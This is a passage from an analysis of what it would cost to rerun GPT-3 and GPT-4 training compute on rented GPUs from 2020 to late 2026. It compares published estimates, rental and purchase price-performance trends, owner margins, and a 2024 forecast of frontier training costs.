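The implied prices cannot be combined with other B200 figures into a longer price history. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes separate B200 measures for May and November and warns that they use a different method. They also give only percentage changes, not dollar amounts, so they cannot fill in the months between the spring and autumn prices.

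## GPT-3 and GPT-4 priced at successive dates

Renting enough chips to repeat GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $3.5 million in mid-2020, $375,000 in October 2025 and $600,000 in October 2026. Repeating GPT-4's would have cost about $25 million in October 2025 and $40 million in October 2026. These figures all come from the same formula, with utilization fixed at 40%. Published estimates for the two models use other assumptions and can differ from these by a factor of two or three.

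### Published estimates for GPT-3

The best-known estimate of GPT-3's training cost is $4.6 million. Li calculated it in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written in 2020 for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li assumed that a V100 would perform 28 trillion useful FLOP/s and rent for $1.50 an hour. At that speed, one V100 would need about 355 years, or 3.1 million hours, to do GPT-3's training computation.

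The hourly price of $1.50 was low for 2020, when Amazon charged about $2 even with a one-year commitment. Li describes it in one place as the cheapest three-year rate available and in another as Lambda's own hourly price, so it is unclear how long a renter would have had to commit.

The assumed speed was also low, at 22% of the V100's 16-bit peak. Li doubted that real training would get close to that peak, and instead doubled the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 14 trillion FLOP/s. The same post mentions speedups of up to four times for some language models. Assuming a fourfold speedup instead of a twofold one would have halved the cost.

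At $1.50 an hour and 40% utilization, training GPT-3 in the cloud would have cost $2.6 million, less than the $4.6 million that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) treats as the minimum. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) presents Li's $4.6 million as an estimate of what the model cost, but the figure isn't a record of OpenAI's spending. When Li wrote the post, OpenAI had not yet given details of its training setup.

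The highest estimate of what OpenAI spent on the GPT-3 run is $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. At Amazon's on-demand price of $3.06 per V100-hour, a $12 million bill would imply a utilization of only about 18%.

OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3 and released in May 2022, is the closest thing to an actual rerun. According to the training logbook, the run took 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. Cottier and colleagues used this figure to test their own methods. They estimated $1.5 million from cloud prices, which was 25% too low, and $700,000 from hardware depreciation, which was 65% too low. A separate estimate of $1.7 million, with a 90% interval from $1.5 million to $2.3 million, came closer.

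The same test on BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, gave an error in the other direction. The BLOOM project had a grant of about $3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy, so the run probably cost about $1.2 million. The estimate from cloud prices was $2 million, about two thirds too high. Two cases are too few to show a consistent bias, but they suggest that even a careful estimate for a single run can be wrong by half or more.

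### Published estimates for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training run had an amortized cost of $40 million, which includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. They estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and assume that it loses 28% of its value each year.

A rough calculation explains the difference between $800 million and $40 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have started in May. By then the A100 had been available for nearly two years, and the hardware would have been worth about $455 million. Depreciation over the next three months comes to about $38 million, and electricity accounts for most of the rest of the $40 million.

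The same researchers' estimate from cloud prices is about twice as high. It first appeared in Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which put the cost of GPT-4's compute at $78 million, according to ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*. The researchers normally use the price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below public rates. They still expect this method to overestimate what leading developers pay, since most of these companies own their chips or have private deals.

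*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) starts its projections of future training costs from $50 million, an earlier Epoch AI estimate with a 90% interval of $30 million to $90 million. The top of that interval is three times the bottom. Scharre's interval for GPT-4's training compute, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is slightly wider, with a ratio of about 3.5, so the cost interval seems to leave little room for uncertainty about the price of the chips.

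In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), Patel and Wong of SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4's training compute cost $63 million, assuming that an A100 rented for about $1 an hour. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised the paywalled article after its contents leaked. Renting the 25,000 A100s in the estimate for 90 to 100 days at exactly $1 an hour would cost $54 million to $60 million, so the assumed rate was probably closer to $1.10.

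Patel and Wong also calculated that 8,192 H100s could repeat the training in about 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. This would require about 56% utilization in BF16, compared with the 32–36% they believed OpenAI had achieved on A100s. The $2 rate was also well below the one-year contract price of about $3 at the time. At 40% utilization and the contract price, the rerun would have cost about $45 million.

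### One method for every date

The table below applies the same formula to both models at each date, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. For each date, it uses the chip with the lowest price per operation among those with a usable price, excluding Blackwell chips, which have no comparable price series. The prices up to March 2026 are for one-year commitments. The 2022 price is Google's on-demand A100 rate of $2.93, less its 37% discount for a one-year commitment.

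| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Price per GPU-hour | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | V100 | Amazon list price | $2.00 | $3.5 million | $233 million |
| Late 2020 | A100 | Amazon list price | $2.40 | $1.7 million | $112 million |
| 2022 | A100 | Google list price | $1.85 | $1.3 million | $86 million |
| First half of 2023 | H100 | Contract | $3.05 | $670,000 | $45 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | H100 | Contract | $2.00 | $440,000 | $29 million |
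| October 2025 | H100 | Contract | $1.70 | $375,000 | $25 million |
| March 2026 | H100 | Contract | $2.35 | $520,000 | $35 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | $600,000 | $40 million |
| November 28, 2026 | H100 | Implied price | $2.95 | $650,000 | $43 million |

Each cost is the rental price per GPU-hour multiplied by the number of GPU-hours. GPT-3's training compute takes 1.74 million GPU-hours on V100s, 700,000 on A100s or 220,000 on H100s. GPT-4's takes 117 million on V100s, 47 million on A100s or 14.7 million on H100s.

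The GPT-4 figures for 2020 are hypothetical, since the model did not exist yet. Performing its training computation in 95 days would have taken about 51,000 V100s, and probably no one could have rented that many.

OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, provides a check on the 2022 row. It cost $1.98 million, while the table gives $1.3 million for GPT-3's compute that year. At Google's on-demand price instead of the one-year price, the table's figure would be $2.05 million. This close match may be luck, because the cost of a real run also depends on how well the software works and how often the hardware fails. Still, the comparison suggests that the 2022 figure is roughly right and perhaps a little low.

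The 2024 price of $2 per H100-hour matches the general market rate that Epoch AI used in its work on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI paid between $1.50 and $3 per H100-hour for GPT-4.5's training run, which probably took place between May and September 2024. At those prices, GPT-4's compute would have cost between $22 million and $44 million.

The apparent halving of GPT-4's cost between 2022 and early 2023 is much less certain, because the table switches from Google's list prices to a survey of contracts. Patel and Wong thought a large customer could rent an A100 for about $1 an hour. At that price, GPT-4's compute would have cost $47 million in 2022, almost the same as on H100s the following year. Much of the saving from the H100 may therefore have come only later, as its rental price fell.

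By mid-October 2026, repeating GPT-4's training compute on H100s cost only about 10% less than in the first half of 2023, when OpenAI released the model. The cost fell 44% by October 2025, but price increases over the following year reversed most of that drop.

Rental prices in late 2026 also changed enough within a few weeks to alter the estimate noticeably. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, cites data from the index company Ornn showing that H100 rental prices rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. That increase raised the estimated cost of GPT-4's compute from $40 million to $48 million. Five weeks later, the estimate based on the index of completed rentals was $40 million again, but that index is a different source, so prices may not have fallen.

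### When a newer chip was cheaper

The main table uses H100s from 2023 onwards because only their contract prices allow a consistent comparison. But at some points in 2026, a renter could have done the same computation more cheaply on B200s.

The next table gives the cost of GPT-4's compute on each chip, using prices from the same source and date. The third column assumes 40% utilization for both chips. The fourth assumes instead that a B200 is 1.85 times as fast as an H100, as NVIDIA measured for GPT-3 with its April 2025 software. The first two rows use the H200, which is as fast as the H100, in its place.

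| Date and price series | B200 price per hour | B200 cost at 40% utilization | B200 cost at the measured speedup | H100 or H200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026, Ornn | $2.31 | $15 million | $18 million | $30 million |
| About six weeks later, Ornn | $4.95 | $32 million | $39 million | $46 million |
| Spring 2026, SemiAnalysis composite | $3.68 | $24 million | $29 million | $42 million |
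| September 7, 2026, Ornn | $6.75 | $44 million | $54 million | $48 million |
| November 28, 2026, implied price | $9.52 | $62 million | $76 million | $43 million |

The $3.68 figure comes from SemiAnalysis's index page, and the September prices come from 정. Repeating GPT-4's compute on B200s would have cost $15 million to $18 million in early March, compared with $25 million on H100s in October 2025. The lowest cost on any chip may therefore have come a few months later than the main table suggests, and it was probably well below $25 million. The exact timing is uncertain because there is no dollar price for the B200 in October 2025.

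The B200's cost advantage had mostly disappeared by September. Whether it was still cheaper than the H100 depended on which of the two assumed speeds a renter could achieve. By late November, the H100 was cheaper at either speed.

H100 prices alone also understate how much prices rose in 2026. In Ornn's data, the cheapest way to repeat GPT-4's compute cost about $15 million in early March and $44 million in September, almost three times as much. With the measured speedup, the cost rose about 2.6-fold, from $18 million on B200s to $48 million on H100s. Contract prices for H100s rose much less, so renters' costs in 2026 depended heavily on whether they had signed a contract before the shortage.

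### What made the computation cheaper

Between mid-2020 and October 2025, the cost in the main table fell by a factor of 9.3, nearly all of it because chips got faster. An H100 has 7.9 times the 16-bit peak throughput of a V100, while the hourly rental price per chip fell only from $2.00 to $1.70.

| Cause | Mid-2020 to October 2025 | Mid-2020 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 7.9 times cheaper | 7.9 times cheaper |
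| Hourly price | 1.2 times cheaper | 1.4 times more expensive |
| Both together | 9.3 times cheaper | 5.8 times cheaper |
| Both, if utilization also rose from 22% to 40% | 17 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |

This breakdown of the fall in cost makes lower hourly prices look unimportant, because it compares an old chip near the end of its time as the leading product with a newer chip at the same stage. Between those two points, renters paid more per hour for each new generation at first, and then its hourly price fell.

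Following the changes in order is a second way to calculate the total fall in cost. Moving from the V100 to the A100 in late 2020 halved the cost per operation, and moving from the A100 to the H100 almost halved it again. Together, the two moves made the computation about 4 times cheaper. The price of an A100 also fell by 23% between late 2020 and 2022, and the price of an H100 fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. Those price falls made the computation another 2.3 times cheaper, which gives the same total of about 9.3 times.

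Both ways of dividing the fall are correct. The first separates the technical improvement of the chips from their hourly rental price. The second separates what a renter saved immediately by switching chips from what they saved later by waiting for prices to fall. This second division is more useful for deciding when to rent, but less reliable because the move to the H100 coincides with the change from list prices to contract prices.

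The contribution of utilization is the hardest to measure. The main table assumes 40% utilization throughout, so it excludes any savings from improvement. If Li's 22% was realistic for V100s in 2020, GPT-3's compute would have cost $6.2 million then at Amazon's one-year price, and the rise to 40% would have reduced the cost by a further factor of 1.8.

Later evidence fits a gradual improvement in utilization. Patel and Wong estimated that GPT-4's training reached 32–36% on A100s in 2022. They blamed frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies, slow connections between parts of the cluster, and time that chips spent waiting for one another's results. Meta reached 41% on H100s for Llama 3 405B, and Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark reached 54% on a small H100 cluster in December 2024.

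But these runs differ in model design and number of chips as well as date, so they don't isolate the effect of better software. Li's 22% is also not based on a direct measurement. If V100s had achieved the fourfold speedup that Li mentions, their utilization would already have been about 45% in 2020. A 1.8-fold gain since then is plausible, but so is a much smaller one.

The table leaves out savings from lower precision. Training in FP8 would cut each H100 cost by a little under a third, to about $260,000 for GPT-3 in October 2025. The table's costs are in the dollars of each date, and adjusting them for inflation would make the fall since 2020 somewhat larger and the rise in 2026 slightly smaller.

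### Annual rates of change

From mid-2020 to October 2025, the rerun cost fell by about 34% a year, halving roughly every 20 months. Over the whole period to October 2026, it fell by an average of only 24% a year because it rose in the last twelve months. The percentages are the same for both models.

The rate of decline depends a lot on the starting point. Beginning with the A100 in November 2020, only a few months later, halves the initial cost and makes the decline much slower. Allowing for low utilization in 2020 makes it faster.

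| Starting point | To October 2025 | To October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 in mid-2020, 40% utilization | 34% lower per year | 24% lower per year |
| V100 in mid-2020, 22% utilization | 41% lower per year | 31% lower per year |
| A100 in November 2020, 40% utilization | 26% lower per year | 16% lower per year |

All the later points in this comparison use H100s at 40% utilization. The cost fell in large steps as new chips became available to rent, and more slowly in between, so none of these averages describes a typical year very well. Between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, while the H100 remained the chip in use, the cost fell by about 21% a year.

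The main table shows a 61% rise from October 2025 to October 2026, part of which may come from switching from contract prices to the prices of completed rentals. The contract price rose 38% in five months, but annualizing that increase would be misleading because it would imply that the cost more than doubled in a year.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites industry sources in the Chinese press who had heard of the 40% increase in one-year contract prices but thought the real increase was smaller. Its 20–30% increase, starting from $1.70, would put GPT-4's compute at $30 million to $33 million in the spring of 2026, instead of $35 million. The report covers China, where US export controls affect chip supply, so it may not be a good guide to prices elsewhere.

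The fall before October 2025 is also an unreliable basis for predicting later costs. Projecting the 34% decline forward by a year would have given a cost of about $17 million for GPT-4's compute in October 2026, less than half the $40 million that the index of completed rentals implies.

### Why estimates for the same run differ

Published cost estimates for the original GPT-4 run largely agree on the hardware and differ mostly on the price of a chip-hour. Running 25,000 A100s for 95 days used 57 million chip-hours, so dividing each estimate by 57 million gives its implied hourly price.

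| Estimate for GPT-4 on A100s | Total | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, amortized | $40 million | $0.70 |
| Scharre | $50 million | $0.88 |
| Patel and Wong | $63 million | $1.10 |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud prices | $78 million | $1.37 |
| Google's one-year list price, 2022 | $105 million | $1.85 |
| Google's on-demand list price, 2022 | $167 million | $2.93 |

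The highest total is more than four times the lowest, although all six are for the same number of hours on the same chip. The amortized price is low because it leaves out the cloud company's profit, the building and its staff. The on-demand price is high because it has to cover the time when no one is renting the chip. OpenAI trained on Microsoft's cloud and is unlikely to have paid Google's public rate, so the last two rows show what an ordinary customer might have paid, not what GPT-4 cost OpenAI.

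The original run also costs more than the main table's figure for the same chip and price. At Google's one-year rate, it costs $105 million here and $86 million in the table, because utilization was about a third in the original run and is 40% in the table.

Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million, compared with $40 million for the final run alone. Their development figure for GPT-3 is $4 million. They estimate that development takes about 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, so the GPT-3 run by itself would have an amortized cost of nearly $2 million. The $4 million figure therefore does not confirm Li's $4.6 million, which covers only the run.

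Whatever price is used, GPT-4's rerun cost is also uncertain because its training compute is uncertain. With Scharre's 90% interval for the compute, the rerun cost in mid-October 2026 could be from $21 million to $75 million. The wider interval in Epoch AI's database gives $16 million to $85 million. For their amortized method, Cottier and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

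These differences matter most when someone takes the starting figure from one source and the final figure from another. The main table shows an eightfold fall in the cost of GPT-3 between 2020 and December 2024, but comparing the $12 million estimate for 2020 with Patel and Nishball's $162,000 for December 2024 gives a 74-fold fall. The $12 million probably reflects low utilization and high prices, while the $162,000 is for well-tuned FP8 training on a small cluster at the owner's cost. Similarly, the cost of GPT-4 hardly fell at all within about a year if A100s are priced at $1 and H100s at the contract price, but comparing the $78 million on A100s with the $21.5 million for a rerun on H100s suggests that it fell by almost three quarters.

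Comparisons within one method are much more stable. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as amortized costs, but that the cost of leading training runs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.5 and 2.4 times a year. Scharre notes that in projections, an error in the starting cost stays proportionally the same, while an error in the growth rate gets larger each year.

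Under any reasonable set of assumptions, the cost of rerunning GPT-3's training fell from millions of dollars in 2020 to a few hundred thousand in October 2025. It fell by a factor of 7 assuming Li's price of $1.50 and 40% utilization in 2020, and by a factor of 17 assuming Amazon's price and 22% utilization.

The approximate cost of rerunning GPT-4's training is also fairly certain. With the central estimate of its compute, a rerun costs between $25 million and $45 million at every H100 price in the main table. The median advertised price of $3.53 that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026 would raise that month's figure to $52 million.

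Rental prices certainly rose in 2026, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Prices for one-year contracts and completed rentals rose during the year, as did Ornn's prices, although SemiAnalysis' slow-moving composite index had not risen by March. Estimates range from 20–30% for H100s in China by the spring to almost threefold for the cheapest chip in Ornn's data between March and September.

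## Rental cost against purchase prices and FLOP per dollar

Companies that bought AI chips kept getting more performance per dollar, even though renting the chips became more expensive in 2026. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year. The rent for a fixed amount of computation fell more slowly over those years, and most of that saving then disappeared within twelve months. Forecasts of training costs usually start from purchase prices, but most organisations that want to repeat an old training run would have to rent.

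### Two measures of price-performance

A chip's price-performance is its peak throughput divided by its purchase price. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the price-performance of GPUs for machine learning doubled about every 2.1 years, and later cost studies have used this estimate most. Scharre gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.91 years and says the data covered 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023. For nearly 2,000 GPUs of all kinds, the doubling time was 2.5 years.

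If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, it grows 39% a year. The same computation then costs 1 ÷ 1.39, or 72%, of what it did a year earlier, so its cost falls 28% a year.

The 2023 estimate is based on speed in FP32, a 32-bit format, so it leaves out the one-time gains from lower precision and from circuits built for matrix multiplication, as Cottier and colleagues point out. A V100, for example, is about nine times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit.

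Epoch AI's 2026 series works differently. For each quarter, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The series weights each chip by its share of spending. It covers 24 chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and include only the chip or module, not the rest of the server.

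This series measures performance as peak bit-operations per second, which is peak throughput multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 trillion in BF16 (989 trillion × 16) and the same in FP8, where it is twice as fast on numbers half as long. Moving to a shorter format raises the score only if throughput rises by a larger factor than the number of bits falls.

The 49% growth rate has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and implies that the cost of a bit-operation fell by about 33% a year. Without adjusting for inflation, the growth rate was 45% and the cost fell by 31% a year.

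Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s at nearly constant prices. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Two of these, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

Part of that late growth would not help someone repeating a 16-bit training run. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, NVIDIA's AI chip from 2016. In 16-bit, the GB300 peaks at about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and the P100 at 19 trillion, so the GB300 is about 130 times as fast. The higher figure seems to come from the GB300's 4-bit speed, which NVIDIA raised by more than its speed in other formats.

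By Epoch AI's measure, a GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. In 16-bit arithmetic it would offer only about 1.5 times as much, which is less than the 1.76 times of the older GB200. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed would also lower the growth between the first and last quarters of the series from about 40% to about 30% a year. (The 49% is higher because it comes from a trend fitted through all twelve quarters.)

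Renters also can't get some of the highest performance per dollar in the series. Google's TPU v6e chip offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Renters pay Google's margin as well.

### Rents and purchase prices since 2020

The table compares the yearly fall in rerun costs with the fall that each price-performance trend implies. The rerun costs are not adjusted for inflation, so the table uses Epoch AI's unadjusted growth rate.

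| Measure | Period | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU purchase prices, FP32 | 2010–2023 | 28% |
| AI chip purchase prices, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 31% |
| Rerun cost, starting with the V100 | Mid-2020 to October 2025 | 34% |
| Rerun cost, starting with the A100 | November 2020 to October 2025 | 26% |
| Rerun cost, H100 only | Early 2023 to October 2025 | 21% |
| Rerun cost, starting with the V100 | Mid-2020 to October 2026 | 24% |

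Estimates of how much compute costs changed over the five years to October 2025 are similar whether they use rents or purchase prices. In 2020, someone could have predicted the cost of rerunning GPT-3 fairly accurately by using the 2.1-year doubling time for FLOP per dollar.

Rents and purchase prices often diverged over shorter periods. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. The one-year rent for the same chip fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025.

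At first, the Blackwell generation improved the price-performance of purchased chips more than it lowered H100 rents. Chips bought in 2025 had on average 91% better price-performance than those bought in 2024, but the H100's rent fell by only 15% between late 2024 and October 2025. Renters who could get Blackwell chips would have saved more than 15%, but there is no comparable rental series to measure how much.

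Successive chips also improved more slowly per dollar of purchase price than per dollar of rent. Cottier and colleagues list a V100 at $11,458 in 2018. An H100 cost 2.6 times as much in 2023 and was 7.9 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought about three times the speed. The rental price per operation fell by a factor of about five between the V100 in 2020 and the H100 in early 2023, partly because the V100 figure is a list price and the H100 figure is a contract price.

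### What an hour's rent pays for

The rent on a chip has to cover the chip's purchase price over its useful life, interest on that money, electricity, data center space, repairs and staff. Whatever is left is the owner's margin.

Patel and Nishball put the price of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000 in August 2025. Storage, networking and other items brought the total to $250,000, or about $31,000 per chip. These figures are uncertain, since one eighth of the server price is $23,750, which is less than the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives for the chip alone. The server price is for a very large buyer, so discounts may explain the difference.

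The breakdown below roughly reconstructs Patel and Nishball's figure of $1.42 per GPU-hour for the owner's total cost. It assumes that the equipment lasts five years, interest is 10% a year and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their energy figures for training GPT-3 imply that each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws about 1.8 kilowatts.

| Part of the owner's cost | Per GPU-hour |
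|---|---|
| Depreciation of $31,250 over five years | $0.71 |
| Interest | $0.23 |
| Electricity | $0.14 |
| Space, repairs, staff and everything else | $0.34 |
| Total | $1.42 |

The assumed lifetime matters most. Depreciation would be $0.89 an hour over four years and $0.59 over six. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed that developers replace chips after two years. On that assumption, a $26,000 H100 would lose $1.48 of value an hour, which is more than the entire $1.42.

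With the owner's cost held at $1.42, the margin changed much more than the rent did. The last column shows the share of time an owner would have to rent out the chip to cover its costs, assuming all costs are fixed.

| Date | Rent per GPU-hour | Margin | Margin as a share of rent | Break-even occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $0.28 | 16% | 84% |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.93 | 40% | 60% |
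| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $1.32 | 48% | 52% |

The rent rose by 61% over the year and the margin grew almost fivefold. An owner whose H100s stood idle a fifth of the time would have lost money in October 2025 but made a good profit a year later.

The real margins were probably smaller than these. EconoTimes describes the $2.74 index as covering rentals from neoclouds, which tend to pay more for equipment and loans than the largest companies. The $2.74 also comes from a different kind of price series than the two earlier rents, as explained in the section on rental prices. But an H100 bought in 2025 did not become much more expensive to own in 2026, so most of the increase in rent must have gone to owners.

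### Why the margin grew instead of disappearing

If anyone could build and rent out chips freely, competition would push rents towards the owner's cost. Older chips would rent for less than that, because they compete with newer ones.

Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, which would put the GB200 at about $2.27 an hour. Its Blackwell chips are roughly 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If renters could get as many GB200s as they wanted at $2.27, an H100 would have to rent for about $1.00 an hour to be equally attractive. Its owner would never recover the full investment at that price, but would still rent it out, because electricity and other running costs are only about $0.48 an hour.

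That is roughly what the industry had expected. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts even criticised cloud companies for assuming their GPUs would last six years.

But renters could not get Blackwell chips for close to what they cost to own. In late November 2026, the B200's implied rent of $9.52 was about four times the estimated cost of owning a GB200. The B300 rented for $10.85, according to EconoTimes, but its 16-bit speed is about the same as the B200's, so each 16-bit operation cost about 60% more on a B300 than on an H100. Owners of H100s could charge far more than $1.00 because Blackwell chips had become so expensive to rent.

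When prices rise, neoclouds hurry to secure more hardware before it gets more expensive, which SemiAnalysis argues tightens supply further. Higher rents also make old chips worth keeping for longer. Some renters have extended H100 contracts to 2028, about six years after the chip's launch, so the assumption that analysts criticised now looks reasonable for this generation.

Something similar happened when the H100 was new. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* says rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8 during the first shortage. At $4.70, an owner could recover the investment in under 1.5 years. With the running costs in the breakdown above, an H100 bought for $31,250 would pay for itself in about 1.6 years at $2.74 an hour, compared with 2.9 years at $1.70. The 2026 shortage was therefore nearly as profitable for existing owners as the first one, even though rents were much lower.

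Rents fell for a long time after the first shortage. That is a reason to expect the 2026 margins to shrink eventually, but it is little help in predicting when.

### Amortized estimates and cloud estimates

The difference between owning and renting also explains the gap between Cottier and colleagues' two estimates for GPT-4, $40 million amortized and $78 million at cloud prices.

The amortized method charges a run for the value that the chips, servers and network lose during the hours it uses:

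hourly charge per chip = value at the start of training × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate equivalent to the assumed loss of 28% a year. Electricity is added separately. On average, AI chips make up 44% of the result, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%.

Across all the models, the cloud estimates were on average about twice as high as the amortized ones, and the H100 breakdown shows where such a gap comes from. The amortized method counts depreciation and electricity, which come to $0.85 an hour, half of the $1.70 rent in October 2025. The other half paid for interest, buildings, staff and the margin.

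At $2.74 an hour, the rent was 3.2 times the $0.85, so a factor of two does not reliably convert one kind of estimate into the other.

The assumed 28% yearly loss of value is also somewhat doubtful. It is based on the 2.1-year doubling time and assumes that a chip loses value as fast as new chips improve. Actual prices have fallen more slowly. The A100's price fell from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022, or about 9% a year, and Epoch AI's H100 prices fell by about 7% a year. Used chips probably lose value faster than this, since most of these prices are for new chips.

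The choice of depreciation rate makes little difference to the estimates. With slower depreciation, a run uses up a smaller share of the equipment's value, but the equipment is worth more when the run begins. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate to about 21% a year, their cost estimates fell by an average of only 15%. Raising it to about 34% increased them by 10%.

### How fast frontier training costs have grown

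The two methods' estimates are much closer for growth than for the level of costs. Since 2016, the amortized cost of leading runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and the cloud cost by a factor of 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1). The difference between these growth rates is not statistically significant.

This agreement depended on the ratio of rents to ownership costs staying roughly constant, and the data end in 2023. A series based on cloud rents and extended to late 2026 would show faster growth than one based on amortized costs, because the rise in rents would count as growth in training costs.

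The choice of models affects the estimated growth rate more than the choice of method does. Without the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess, the amortized cost grew by a factor of about 3 a year. The earlier Epoch AI study found that costs for large systems grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year between 2015 and 2022, partly because a few exceptionally large early runs, such as AlphaGo Zero, raised costs at the start of the period.

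Scharre used a different method from Cottier and colleagues but found a similar rate of cost growth. The compute used for the largest models was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year. Dividing that by the 1.39-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives cost growth of about 2.4 times a year. Better chips slowed the rise in costs, but developers increased their use of compute far faster than chips improved.

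Grok-3 came out after the period the data cover, so it can be used to check whether the trend continued. It was released about two years after GPT-4 and took about 22 times as much compute. Renting H100s for that much compute would have cost about $650 million at the one-year contract price of late 2024. If the cloud estimate of $78 million for GPT-4 grew 2.5 times a year for two years, it would reach $490 million, or between $340 million and $750 million using the 90% interval for the growth rate. Grok-3's rental cost is within that range, so the trend seems to have continued at least until its release.

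Extending the amortized trend, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Testing a forecast from 2024

In March 2024, Scharre projected the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times GPT-4's compute. A Biden administration executive order had set this as the threshold above which developers had to report a model to the US government. Scharre wanted to know how many organisations could afford such a run in later years.

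The calculation starts from the estimate of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022. Scaling it up to 10²⁶ FLOP gives $238 million, and improvements in hardware bring that down to $155 million by early 2024. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same run costs $30 million in 2029. These are 2022 dollars, and the projection includes no improvement in training methods. (Scharre made a separate and much steeper projection for training a model of equal capability.)

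A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours in BF16 at 40% utilization. The table multiplies those hours by the hourly rent at four dates. The adjustment to 2022 dollars assumes that overall prices rose about 11% from 2022 to October 2025 and 3% a year after that.

| Date | Scharre's trend | Rent on H100s | Rent in 2022 dollars | Rent compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | $137 million | $165 million | $154 million | 1.1 times |
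| October 2025 | $86 million | $119 million | $107 million | 1.2 times |
| March 2026 | $75 million | $165 million | $147 million | 2.0 times |
| Mid-October 2026 | $62 million | $192 million | $168 million | 2.7 times |

The forecast was fairly accurate for renters until late 2025 but badly wrong a year later. Uncertainty about the pace of hardware improvement does not explain the miss. The 95% interval for the doubling time gives a projected cost of $46 million to $80 million in October 2026, and the actual rent was more than twice the top of that range.

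Scharre's starting cost, however, lies between the amortized and cloud estimates for GPT-4, so it is not quite a rental cost. Some of the gap in the table therefore existed from the start. The gap was only about 10% in 2024, so the difference in price basis cannot explain most of the later error either.

For owners, the same forecast was very accurate. At Patel and Nishball's $1.42 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s cost about $100 million in August 2025, or $90 million in 2022 dollars. Scharre's trend gives $91 million for that month. The match is this close partly by luck, but newer hardware also supports the forecast.

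In July 2026, a Blackwell chip cost a large owner about $1.86 an hour. At 40% utilization, the run would have cost that owner $57 million, or about $71 million if a Blackwell chip is only 1.85 times as fast as an H100, as in NVIDIA's early GPT-3 test. Those costs are $51 million to $62 million in 2022 dollars, below the $67 million on Scharre's trend.

So hardware improved at least as fast as Scharre assumed, but the forecast failed for renters because scarcity drove up the margin. This makes the projection less useful for its purpose, because the organisations whose access to powerful models is in doubt would mostly have to rent. Scharre calls the question of whose cost an estimate describes particularly relevant to how widely such models will spread.

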